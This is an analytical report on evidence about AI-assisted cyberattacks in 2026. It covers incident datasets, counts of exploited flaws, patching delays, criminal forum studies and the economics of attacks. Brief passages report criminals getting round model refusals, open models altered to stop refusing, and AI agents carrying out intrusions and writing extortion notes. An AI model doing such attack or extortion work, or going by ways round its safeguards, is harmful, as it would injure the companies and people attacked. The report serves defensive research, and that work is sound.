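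The research group Epoch AI combines the results of cyber tests into one index. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3, the best open model on the index, matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This estimate is newer than AISI's and is the best current figure. It falls at the upper end of AISI's range. On Epoch AI's broader index of general ability, open models have lagged by an average of only four months since January 2026.

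The two cyber estimates use different tests, so comparing them can't show whether the lag has stopped shrinking. AISI warned in July that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A lag of several months can also mean a large difference in ability. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model six and a half months behind can handle tasks only about 40% as long as the best model can.

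OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open model will match it in May or June 2027. Someone with suitable hardware could then run a model of that strength without applying for access to Daybreak.

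## Counts of attacks, exploited flaws and time to respond

If models help attackers as much as the tests and case reports suggest, there should eventually be more attacks, more exploited flaws, or less time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack. Many of these figures got worse in 2026, but some would have done so without AI, because software companies published far more flaws and investigators looked harder for signs of AI.

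### 289 reported attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, built it from reports by AI companies, security firms, governments and journalists.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI carried out steps itself | Share |
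|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Each entry is graded on the strength of the evidence that AI was involved. The 146 "confirmed" entries rest on a statement from the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as recovered prompts. In the 110 "strong" entries, a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as comments in the code. The remaining 33 are "suspected", often because the only evidence is a single second-hand report or the attacker's own claim.

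The grades don't show whether an attack succeeded, and some entries record failed attempts, such as a call to the password company LastPass in the cloned voice of its chief executive. Each operation is one entry, whether it reached one person or hundreds of companies. A single publication can add several entries, as Microsoft and OpenAI's first disclosure did in February 2024, when it supplied five of that year's 27 entries.

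The total therefore includes only what people noticed and chose to report. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers. MIT classifies reports from another public collection, the AI Incident Database, and warns that voluntary reporting inevitably brings some sampling bias.

The share in the last column is more informative than the total, because a general increase in reporting would raise both columns before it. The share rose from 16% to 45% in a year, which fits AI companies' reports that attackers have shifted from asking AI for advice to delegating work to it. But published cases overrepresent heavy automation, so the true share is probably lower.

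In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) counts 154 open-source attack frameworks. Twenty-six groups have used 14 of them in real attacks, and seven frameworks have been linked to confirmed breaches. Most of the published frameworks have no known criminal user, though investigators often can't tell which tool an intruder ran.

Evidence that an attacker used AI can be weak. In November 2026, the German web host Mittwald disclosed that an intruder had compromised 56 customer projects over eight days. Its managing director believed the attacker had used AI because only seconds passed between steps that would take a person much longer. Martin (2026) points out in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the company gave no other evidence and that an ordinary script can be just as fast. As more victims come to expect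 AI, more will report it on similar evidence.

### National counts

Switzerland confirmed its first attacks by AI agents in late November 2026. Four of the five attacks succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the targets were operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water suppliers. The attackers got into two of these but caused no major disruption.

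The small and medium-sized companies among the victims came forward voluntarily, and a company is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, so the figure of four out of five is not a success rate. In its first notice, two days earlier, the Swiss agency said the agents had succeeded in every case known at that point, and nobody has explained why the figures changed. The agency also said the number of AI attack tools freely reachable online had nearly doubled since October, but researchers may run many of these tools, as they may with the exposed ARTEX control panels.

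Italy's national response team reported in the same week that it had seen agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours, but it published no total. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but doesn't give a count either.

The agency describes the attacks more precisely, saying that the agents found passwords that developers had left in published code, services that required no login, and cloud systems with the wrong settings. An exposed key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. According to Martin, the NCSC says the frameworks search exhaustively, learn from failure at once and cost little to run, but are noisy. Noisy attacks are easier to count, so part of the rise may come from criminals switching to tools that investigators notice.

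Britain publishes a count of its most serious cases. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. The first well-documented campaigns by AI agents date from about the summer of 2025, so agents can't have caused most of that increase. Earlier in 2026, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, told a conference that the rate was still about four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Hostile states had replaced criminals as the source of most of these incidents.

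In Britain, serious incidents more than doubled before agents were in common use, then stayed level over the following months while models improved quickly. This is consistent with the marked rise since September, because the level figure is older and a break-in at a company the size of Brackwater Pumps would rarely count as nationally significant. If agents mostly add small attacks on poorly maintained systems, the national count could exclude nearly all of them.

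### Google's count of exploited flaws

Counting exploited flaws requires less guessing about the attacker's tools, because an analyst only has to establish that someone used the flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month.

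| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Flaws that Google rates high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| All other flaws | 8.25 | 8.25 |

Exploitation of high-risk flaws quadrupled, while exploitation of other flaws did not change. Google calls a flaw high-risk if attackers can exploit it reliably, usually on a wide scale, with a direct effect on the target and no major obstacle. Such flaws would suit an agent working through a long list of companies. If Google had simply become better at noticing attacks, its count for the other flaws should have risen too. Unless Google changed how it rates flaws, the difference is the best evidence in any of the totals that attackers' behaviour has changed.

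The zero-day counts are harder to interpret. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* (2026) reports 100 in 2023 and 78 in 2024, and its figures for business software imply about 90 in 2025. Google's analysts saw "a trend towards stabilization". The monthly average then rose from 8 in 2025 to 11 in the first eight months of 2026, and Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports 22 in August.

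August accounts for much of the rise. An average of 11 a month over eight months makes about 88 zero-days, and August had 22 of them, so the other seven months averaged a little over nine. At that lower rate, a full year would have about 113, a modest increase over the 2023 record. The August count could be the start of a steeper rise or the result of a few campaigns that each used several flaws. Google also revises its numbers when it learns of past incidents.

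Greig reports that Google attributes the growth in exploitation to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into exploits, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The averages only partly support this. The monthly average of exploited flaws rose by seven and that of zero-days by about three, so zero-days account for roughly two-fifths of the increase if the total includes them. Patched flaws still grew faster, from fewer than three a month to between six and seven.

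### A constant share of a larger total

Vendors and researchers published more than 100,000 CVEs (entries in the public register of software flaws) between January and mid-November 2026, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). That is about 300 a day and more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, which has barely changed, the news site Clubic reported in November 2026.

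Even when the share of flaws that are exploited stays constant, the number exploited grows with the total. In 2025 there were at most about 50,000 flaws, and 1.4% of those is 700. The same share of 100,000 is 1,400. That doubling would matter to Brackwater despite the constant percentage, because a company has to fix the flaws in its own software whatever share of the world's flaws they represent.

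The 1,400 figure is an illustration, not a count. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues of exploited flaws, including VulnCheck's and CISA's, recorded 674 new listings in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the total would reach about 900 by mid-November. The share may describe a longer period than 2026, and attackers have had more time to exploit flaws from earlier years. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, cites research that found attackers had exploited 3,769 of 253,912 flaws, or 1.5%.

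Google's figure for the share of flaws exploited is far lower than VulnCheck's, at 0.23% of those published in 2026. The 127 exploited flaws it counted in 2025 were at least 0.25% of that year's total. The two sources differ about sixfold on how many flaws attackers exploit, but both suggest that the share exploited stayed roughly constant.

Zero Day Clock warns against dividing one count by the other in this way. The number of registered flaws grew partly because more organisations may now register them, whereas the catalogues of exploited flaws did not grow for that reason. If many of the additional entries are trivial, a constant share means attackers are exploiting more of the serious ones.

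### What one catalogue sees and another misses

People disagree partly because they look in different places. In November 2026 researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a free program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. VulnCheck had registered many of them and put vulnerable copies of the program online in seven countries as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of their registration, and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws over 23 days.

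VulnCheck added all eight exploited flaws to its catalogue, but CISA's contained none of them, so a company that relied on CISA's list would have seen no reason to hurry. The scale of the activity also depends on what an analyst counts, because the 1,000 attacks came from only 12 internet addresses. Nobody has shown that the attackers used AI, and a conventional scanner could have attacked the decoys just as quickly once someone had written the exploits.

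### Time to exploit and time to patch

Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw becoming public and its first known use in an attack, but companies start counting at different points. VulnCheck's 24 hours start when the flaw is registered, while the security company Rapid7 counts from disclosure and Mandiant from the release of the fix. If a vendor fixes a flaw on 1 March and describes it on 5 March, and the first known attack comes on 6 March, the time to exploit is five days by Mandiant's method and one day by Rapid7's.

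Mandiant's average can be negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers use before the fix exists. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws. They use two of them 60 and 40 days before the fix, and each of the other eight five days after it. The average is minus six days:

(−60 − 40 + 8 × 5) / 10 = −6

Yet for eight of the ten flaws, every company had five days to install the fix. A few zero-days that stayed secret for a long time can make the average negative without any change in how quickly attackers exploit patched flaws. The median, five days in this example, describes the defender's position better. Even a fix for a zero-day is rarely too late for everyone, because attackers often use the flaw against only a few targets before it becomes public.

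Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). Organisations take much longer to respond. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only 54% of the flaws it examined in devices that connect a company's network to the internet during the year, taking a median of 32 days.

If Brackwater installs fixes once a month, a new fix waits about 15 days on average, and more than a week in about 77% of cases. Combining that with Rapid7's 71% gives at least a 54% chance (0.77 × 0.71) that attacks on an exploited flaw start before Brackwater is protected. Those attacks may start on the other side of the world, and an attacker who had to try companies one by one might not reach Brackwater before it installs the fix. A framework that tries thousands of systems at once probably would.

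Installing every update immediately is risky because a faulty one can stop a factory, and the number of updates is growing. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers flaws that lay hidden for years, The Record reports. Abdullahi recommends deciding what to fix first by whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether the system is exposed and how much the business depends on it. These criteria are sensible, but the OpenEMR case shows that a company that consults only one list of exploited flaws can be wrong about the first criterion for weeks.

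### Exploits that don't work

The number of published exploits is another common measure, but AI has made it much less reliable. Most of the hundreds published after October's PHP fixes did not work. Google's analysts describe large numbers of AI-written exploits "that are claimed to work but don't".

Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's staff, who review exploit code, had examined more than 17,800 published exploits and analyses by mid-August 2026, or 87% of the total for all of 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 40% higher than the 2025 total. Fake AI-written exploits are now common whenever a flaw attracts attention, but the most frequent reason for rejecting an entry is that it contains no exploit code. Polished descriptions and empty placeholders outnumber AI-written exploits, whether or not those exploits work.

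Fake exploits take up defenders' time when they can least spare it. A team that takes 20 minutes to test each of 300 supposed exploits would need 100 hours to check them all and find the few that work. Many companies also fix a flaw sooner once an exploit is public, so a fake can lead them to fix a harmless flaw before a dangerous one. Attackers who download the fakes lose time too, but if they launch one, a sensor that counts attempts may record an attack that had no chance of succeeding.

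### How much of the rise comes from AI

Better detection may account for some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If Google's analysts had noticed half of all exploited flaws in 2025, they would have had to notice 83% in 2026 to produce the whole increase from 10.6 to 17.6 a month. That would be a large improvement for one year, and it would have to affect only the high-risk flaws.

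The larger supply of flaws is a better alternative explanation. Google's figures imply about 7,600 newly published flaws a month in 2026, against at most about 4,200 in 2025, an increase of at least 80%. Exploited flaws rose by 67%. If attackers had exploited the same fraction of new flaws as before, the increase would have been similar. But that doesn't explain how they managed the extra work of writing more exploits. Google says only that it is "possible" that models help attackers compare versions of a program and turn patches into exploits.

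AI also adds to the supply of known flaws, mostly through defenders' use of it. Half of the flaws that Google believes AI discovered let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributes this largely to what researchers ask their AI agents to examine. However, about 3% of flaws in both groups rank above medium risk on Google's scale. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited only 1% of AI-discovered flaws by July, and that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was still helping research more than exploitation.

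One serious exception was a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which allowed an attacker to run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within a week. AI contributed to these attacks even if none of the six groups used a model, because the flaw might have stayed hidden without the agent. But it might also have stayed unpatched while someone secretly found and used it, so publishing a flaw with a fix is usually still better.

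Nobody can accurately count the flaws that AI has found, because the public register has no standard label for them and cloud companies often repair such flaws in their own systems without registering them. The register has also grown for other reasons. Greig notes that many of the 2026 disclosures came from a few vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, and annual submissions to the American flaw database had already risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

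Comparing types of software could separate the explanations. A model can easily compare two versions of an open-source web application, because the code is public, but has more trouble with the closed software inside a router. If AI is speeding up exploitation, the time to exploit should have fallen more for open-source web applications than for router software since 2025. Better detection or a general increase in flaws would be more likely to affect both. Google and VulnCheck have the dates needed for this comparison, and a fixed set of decoys running both types of software would remove most of the effect of changes in who is watching for attacks.

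### The 2025 forecast

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment covered the period to 2027, most of which has passed. The agency attached a likelihood to most of its predictions, which makes them easier to check.

| Forecast in May 2025 | Likelihood given | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes intrusions more frequent and intense | Almost certain | A "marked rise" since September, without figures |
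| AI improves existing methods and does not create new ones | Highly likely | Correct so far, by the agency's own account |
| The time from disclosure to exploitation, already days, falls further | Almost certain | Attacks within a day in some cases; AI's share unknown |
| Novice criminals and hacktivists gain, from a low base | Highly likely | Plausible, but few cases involve a true novice |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks from beginning to end | Unlikely | No confirmed case, though exploit_agent automated part of the work |

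The agency correctly predicted the direction of change and the importance of known flaws. It expected AI to contribute most to finding flaws and writing exploits, where Google's counts have risen most clearly.

The NCSC seems to have underestimated criminals. It wrote that in the near term only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while others would adapt commercial and open models to improve what they already did. A year later, according to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all the work when an extortion group stole access tokens from more than 40 organisations. Much of the expertise the group needed was in a model it did not have to build.

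The forecast about full automation still holds, but only narrowly. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for a probability of about 25 to 35%, so a single fully automated attack would not prove the forecast wrong. The forecast also concerned "advanced" attacks and said that skilled people would need to stay involved. The evidence about exploit_agent is not enough to disprove that.

AI's offensive abilities have advanced faster in laboratory tests than in real attacks. On 1 December, after two models had beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The 2025 assessment had warned that "technical surprise is likely" and predicted a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a larger number that don't. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the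 NCSC, said in autumn 2026 that autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on, and that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

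## Criminal markets and the economics of scale

Some researchers study cybercrime through open forums where many criminals discuss their work, rather than by counting attacks on victims. The most detailed forum study found that generative AI had changed little in the business of hacking up to the middle of 2026, just before attacks by AI agents became common. The researchers think a lack of technical skill seldom limited these criminals' income. If they are right, making hacking skills easier to acquire may lead to fewer new victims than the laboratory tests suggest.

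### What criminals wrote about AI

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched it for AI-related words and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

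The total overstates interest in AI because the search words included "model" and "prompt". A small language model picked out 2,603 threads that seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. Roughly 80% of those were relevant, or about 2% of the sample, although the model may have missed others.

People who could already program got most of the benefit. They used chatbots much as they had used search engines and other people's code, to look up errors and save typing. Beginners often couldn't tell which part of a program had failed, so they couldn't ask the model to repair it. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new flaw or to make a remote access trojan harder to detect.

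This finding and Anthropic's can both be true. Anthropic found that nearly two-thirds of the accounts it banned for cyber misuse had sought help with obfuscation, but it counted requests, and only from accounts it had already judged malicious. The forum researchers looked for reports of success. Someone whose disguised malware works also has a reason to keep quiet, since security companies read the same forums.

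Ready-made scripts and services already did most of the technical work, which left little for a chatbot to improve. AI spread furthest in schemes that were heavily automated and earned very little per attempt, such as junk websites that collect advertising revenue, social media bots and some romance scams. These schemes often earned only a few hundred dollars a week and still needed a lot of manual editing.

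In a second sample, which runs to 10 July 2026, forum members widely adopted Claude for programming from January, though mostly for ordinary software rather than anything specific to crime. Many announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. When everyone on a forum can produce software cheaply, it is harder to find buyers than to write the program. Prices for software services fell, and some members mentioned doing low-paid manual work alongside fraud.

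Findings from other forum research are broadly similar. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* revisits several forums a year after the company's first study in November 2023. Many criminals were still sceptical of AI, though there had been a slight shift towards it.

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, examined which stages of fraud criminals discuss in connection with AI. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from Dread, a dark-web forum, dating from February 2018 to January 2026, and sorted its fraud communities into six stages, from hacking tools to money laundering. Talk of AI was concentrated in the early stages, where members exchange tools, stolen data and know-how. The communities for exploiting banks and laundering money hardly mentioned it. The laundering community is small, with 1,626 posts against 31,133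 in the largest, and professional launderers may prefer not to explain their methods. Even so, the pattern suggests that AI had helped criminals prepare a fraud more than it had helped them collect the money.

### Whether the forum evidence is out of date

Hughes and colleagues summarise their advice to governments and industry as "don't panic". Their data end in the month the attack framework ARTEX came out, and the British authorities date the rise in agent-assisted attacks to September. Because the data stop so early, the study is no reason to dismiss the attacks of autumn 2026, and its findings about earlier years may still be right.

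Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed hacking, people would have started selling tools, guides and support for it on the forums, as they did with earlier criminal services. They found almost no such sales. This inference, one of the paper's main ones, is now weaker because ARTEX was free. Criminals could download it without buying anything from one another, so its spread might have left little trace in a forum's marketplace.

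The study's broader theory has proved more accurate. It describes the criminal underground as poor at inventing technology but good at adapting what others have developed, and it predicted that new criminal markets would probably appear once ordinary businesses had got agents working. Penetration testing is one such business, and attackers adopted its frameworks within weeks.

Open forums also give a poor view of the groups that did the most damage in 2026. State agencies don't ask for help there, and established gangs can talk in private channels. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that some communities may have moved to services such as Telegram and Discord.

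### The trade in model access

The first AI products on criminal forums were chatbots such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as unrestricted and often as specially trained on hacking material. Press coverage made them famous, but Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access on the forums and very few reports that the products had been useful. When one of the best-known services closed, the people who claimed to have built it said it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results from a public model.

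The market also offered less variety than it appeared to. Hughes and colleagues cite 2023 research that traced 212 such services to eight underlying ones. Many criminal services run on open models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines these "uncensored" models and describes forum users sharing ways to build cheap substitutes for the commercial criminal products. Sellers can't charge much for something customers can assemble themselves, and interest in these products has declined since early 2024.

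The trade then shifted towards the mainstream models. Forum members resell accounts on the main chatbot services to people who have reached their usage limits, want a cheaper subscription or need to get round a ban. Fraud is common in this market too, and it is hard for cheated buyers to go to the police. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen a notable increase in sellers who take money for Claude access they don't have.

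Stolen access keys are valuable to an attacker because someone else pays for the computing, as one of GTG-50014's victims did for about three weeks. A key's value depends on how long it works. If a buyer will pay $10 for each day of use, a key that works for three weeks is worth $210, and one that the owner cancels after a day is worth $10. Spending limits and alerts for unusual use therefore limit the owner's losses and also make stolen keys less worth buying.

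Safeguards raise costs in a similar way. By late 2024, forum users were complaining that methods for getting round a model's refusals had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards hold back large-scale misuse even when a determined person can defeat them, because a business can't rely on a method that may fail next week. They suggest using criminals' prices to measure this effect. In 2023, for example, one group charged $1 for each fake nude image of a real person. The service would have had few customers if any public chatbot had produced such images on request.

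That protection has probably weakened since. The forum users who turned to open models in 2024 and 2025 found them slow and much less capable, but open models now trail the best commercial ones in cyber tests by only about half a year.

### What security staff can report

Many figures about AI and crime come from surveys of security staff. TechRound cites research by the trade event Infosecurity Europe in which 64% of British cyber leaders thought agentic AI would change cyber defence more than anything else in the following three years. The result reflects what these leaders expect, and perhaps how they will spend their budgets, but it can't be used to estimate how many attacks used an agent, because most of them would have no way of knowing.

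Sundriyal and colleagues cite more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud to the FBI in 2025, with losses of over $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Victims of a fluent scam email also can't easily tell whether a model wrote it, so the true number of cases could be higher or lower.

Staff give more reliable evidence about things they already count. Reuters asked 16 incident response, technology and insurance companies about October 2026, which people in the industry call "Black October". Most reported dramatic increases, many of them between 30% and 100%, according to *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), the Reuters story carried by Claims Journal.

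| Company | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | 72% above October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | 60% above October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | 41% above October 2025; severe incidents level |
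| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | 27% above October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents | No change from October 2025 |

The companies counted different things, so averaging these figures would be misleading. Calls for help can also exaggerate a surge. Sygnia, an Israeli company, rejected as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. If 100 victims each call one company that is full and then a second that accepts them, the industry records 200 calls for 100 break-ins. Counts of accepted cases can understate a surge, because a company with no free staff can't take on more.

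Despite this, the rise was probably real, because so many companies in several countries reported one. But Rapid7's vice president, Christiaan Beek, said that lower-level intrusions were spiking while severe ones were not, and he was wary of the idea that AI-assisted hackers were overwhelming defenders. Sophos was also an exception. It handled no more incidents than a year before but billed 23% more hours, so the average case took more work.

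None of these counts shows how much of the increase came from AI. Defenders' workload is an even less direct measure, because they were struggling with newly found flaws and false alarms as well as attacks, according to *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026).

### The withdrawn ransomware paper

The working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed in its subtitle that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-driven, but there was almost no evidence for this figure. Two of the four researchers were affiliated with the MIT Sloan School of Management and two worked for the security vendor Safe Security. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) repeated the figure to security staff as 80.83% of about 2,800 incidents from 2023 and 2024, and called it "comprehensive, real-world data".

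MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after the security researcher Kevin Beaumont and other experts criticized it. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Beaumont called the findings almost complete nonsense. According to Techzine, specialists couldn't tell how the researchers had established that AI was involved in any attack, and the paper cited malware projects that had been inactive for years. The school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

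A large sample doesn't help if researchers mislabel the cases. Suppose ten gangs carry out 280 attacks each, and eight have used a chatbot at least once, perhaps to translate a message. Researchers who label every attack by those eight gangs as AI-driven will report that 80% of all the attacks were AI-driven, even if almost none of them involved a model.

Other evidence would have cast doubt on the paper's figure at the time. Miessler's public dataset contains 32 reported attacks of all kinds from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers used, or probably used, AI. The paper's figure implies more than 2,200 such attacks for ransomware alone, about 70 times as many. Many attacks are never publicly reported, but such a large gap needs a very good explanation.

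Beaumont's position went too far in the other direction. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as writing that incident responders keep seeing the same entry methods, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices, and that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". He was right about the entry methods, which later investigations of AI-assisted attacks also found. But an entry method doesn't show who wrote the malware or the ransom note, and Anthropic had already described the extortion campaign in which Claude wrote the notes.

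### When an attack pays

Nobody has measured what AI saves criminals across the whole market, but a simple model shows which savings would matter. A criminal who wants money should attack a target when

chance of success × gain from a success > cost of the attempt

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has 100,000 possible targets, a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with each, and a gain of $2,000 per success. Each target is worth $2 on average. If an attempt costs $20 in labour, the group would lose $18 per target, so it would attack none of them. If agents cut the cost to $0.50, it would make $1.50 per target, or $150,000 from the whole list.

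In this example, lower cost is enough to expose 100,000 companies that were previously not worth attacking, even though the agents are no better at breaking in than the people they replace. The increase is also sudden, with no attacks until the cost falls below $3 and all of them by the time it reaches $1. Real targets differ in value, which would make the increase more gradual, but attack counts could still stay level for years while the technology improves and then rise quickly.

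The cost of running a model has already passed through this range. One attempt on the simulated network The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attack that earned an average of $2 per attempt would lose money with Claude but make a profit with DeepSeek, even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeded.

Defenders can also make the attack unprofitable. If most of the companies on the list add a second check at login and the chance of success falls to 1 in 10,000, each target is worth $0.20, less than the $0.50 it costs to attack. Precautions that still let an occasional attack succeed can therefore deter criminals who choose targets by profit, though they are less likely to deter a spy who wants a particular company's designs.

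### Limits after the break-in

The $150,000 figure is right only if the group can deal with all 100 companies it breaks into. For each one, somebody has to read the stolen files, make a credible threat, bargain, receive the payment and launder it. Suppose the group has enough people for only 50.

| Cost per attempt | Victims the group can handle | Best number of targets | Total cost | Income | Profit |
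|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 100 | None | – | – | – |
| $0.50 | 100 | 100,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| $0.50 | 50 | 50,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| $0.05 | 50 | 50,000 | $2,500 | $100,000 | $97,500 |

In the last row, attempts cost a tenth as much, but the group has no reason to attack more companies, so it keeps more of the money. Extortion and laundering now limit the number of attacks, so a better hacking tool hardly matters.

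Hughes and colleagues similarly identify the dull work of administration, customer management and cashing out (turning the proceeds into usable money) as a key obstacle to growth in many kinds of cybercrime. They found no market on the forums for AI services that would do this work, and almost no discussion of using agents for it up to the end of 2025. In 2026 they saw some agents doing routine administration.

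Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters about an October case in which an American company agreed to pay a ransomware gang. When it tried to send the money, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." The gang was evidently not short of break-ins. This is one anecdote from an executive whose company sells help to victims, and the gang may have had other reasons for the delay. But it fits the model, and it would be hard to explain if breaking in were still the main constraint.

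A limit on collecting money doesn't limit the harm to the same extent. A group might break into all 100 companies to find the 50 that would pay the most. If half of the victims would pay $3,000 and half $1,000, attacking all 100 costs $50,000 and collecting from the richer half brings in $150,000. The profit is $100,000, compared with $75,000 from attacking only half the list. The other 50 companies pay nothing, but they still have to remove an intruder, and the group may sell its access to someone else. A model that can read a company's accounts makes this selection much easier.

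Models could also raise the amount a gang can profitably spend on each target. Suppose small companies would pay only $1,000 each, and bargaining with one and laundering the money costs the gang $900. The gang keeps $100 per success, so if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, each target is worth ten cents, less than the 50 cents an attempt costs. If a model did most of the bargaining and cut the $900 to $100, the same target would be worth 90 cents. A company the size of Brackwater Pumps should therefore worry about automated extortion at least as much as about automated hacking.

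Some attackers avoid part of this work. Thieves who take cryptocurrency directly don't have to negotiate, though they still have to launder it. Hackers stole $6 billion from the exchange Binance on the same day that Sygnia was turning victims away. Spies don't need their victims to pay them. The time spent reading what they steal has limited them, but the Russian group GTG-20006 has already used a model to organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

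Competition is another limit. Hughes and colleagues saw returns fall as more people joined the schemes where AI had spread most. Romance scammers complained that targets had become warier of automated messages, and that some now preferred to talk to a chatbot knowingly. Some scammers responded by going back to slower, more personal work that earns more per victim. Ransomware gangs could also face falling returns if several of them break into the same poorly protected companies, because a company that has just paid one gang has less money and more reason to fix its systems.

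These limits also affect the formula of Murray and colleagues, which multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage. Doubling the attempts doubles the damage only if each success does as much harm as before. For ransom payments, that stops being true once the gangs are working at full capacity.

### Who gains more

The best argument that AI favours attackers is David Chismon's, in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker's agent gets clear feedback on whether an exploit worked, and can keep trying until one does. A defender's agent gets no such signal, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an intruder no one has noticed.

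Mistakes also have very different consequences for attackers and defenders. An attacker usually loses almost nothing when an attack fails, but a defender's mistake can disrupt systems that people are using. Martin cites Chismon's examples of an update that cuts off remote access and a firewall rule that stops part of the business. For company directors, such a mistake may be as bad as the attack it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows the defence to human speed.

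Slow patching adds to this, since organisations often take weeks to fix flaws that attackers can now sometimes exploit within a day. When Chismon wrote in September 2026, software makers had been issuing fixes at a record rate for months, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. The NCSC reported such a rise two months later.

The attacks themselves give some reason to doubt that attackers have the advantage. The NCSC says they used no new weaknesses, and that good practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The frameworks also produce a lot of detectable activity. In the attack through ConnectWise, an ordinary lockout rule, which needs no AI, stopped most of the attempts. Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level, as did the totals at Sophos and Huntress, which suggests that the extra attacks mostly hit organisations that were already easy to break into.

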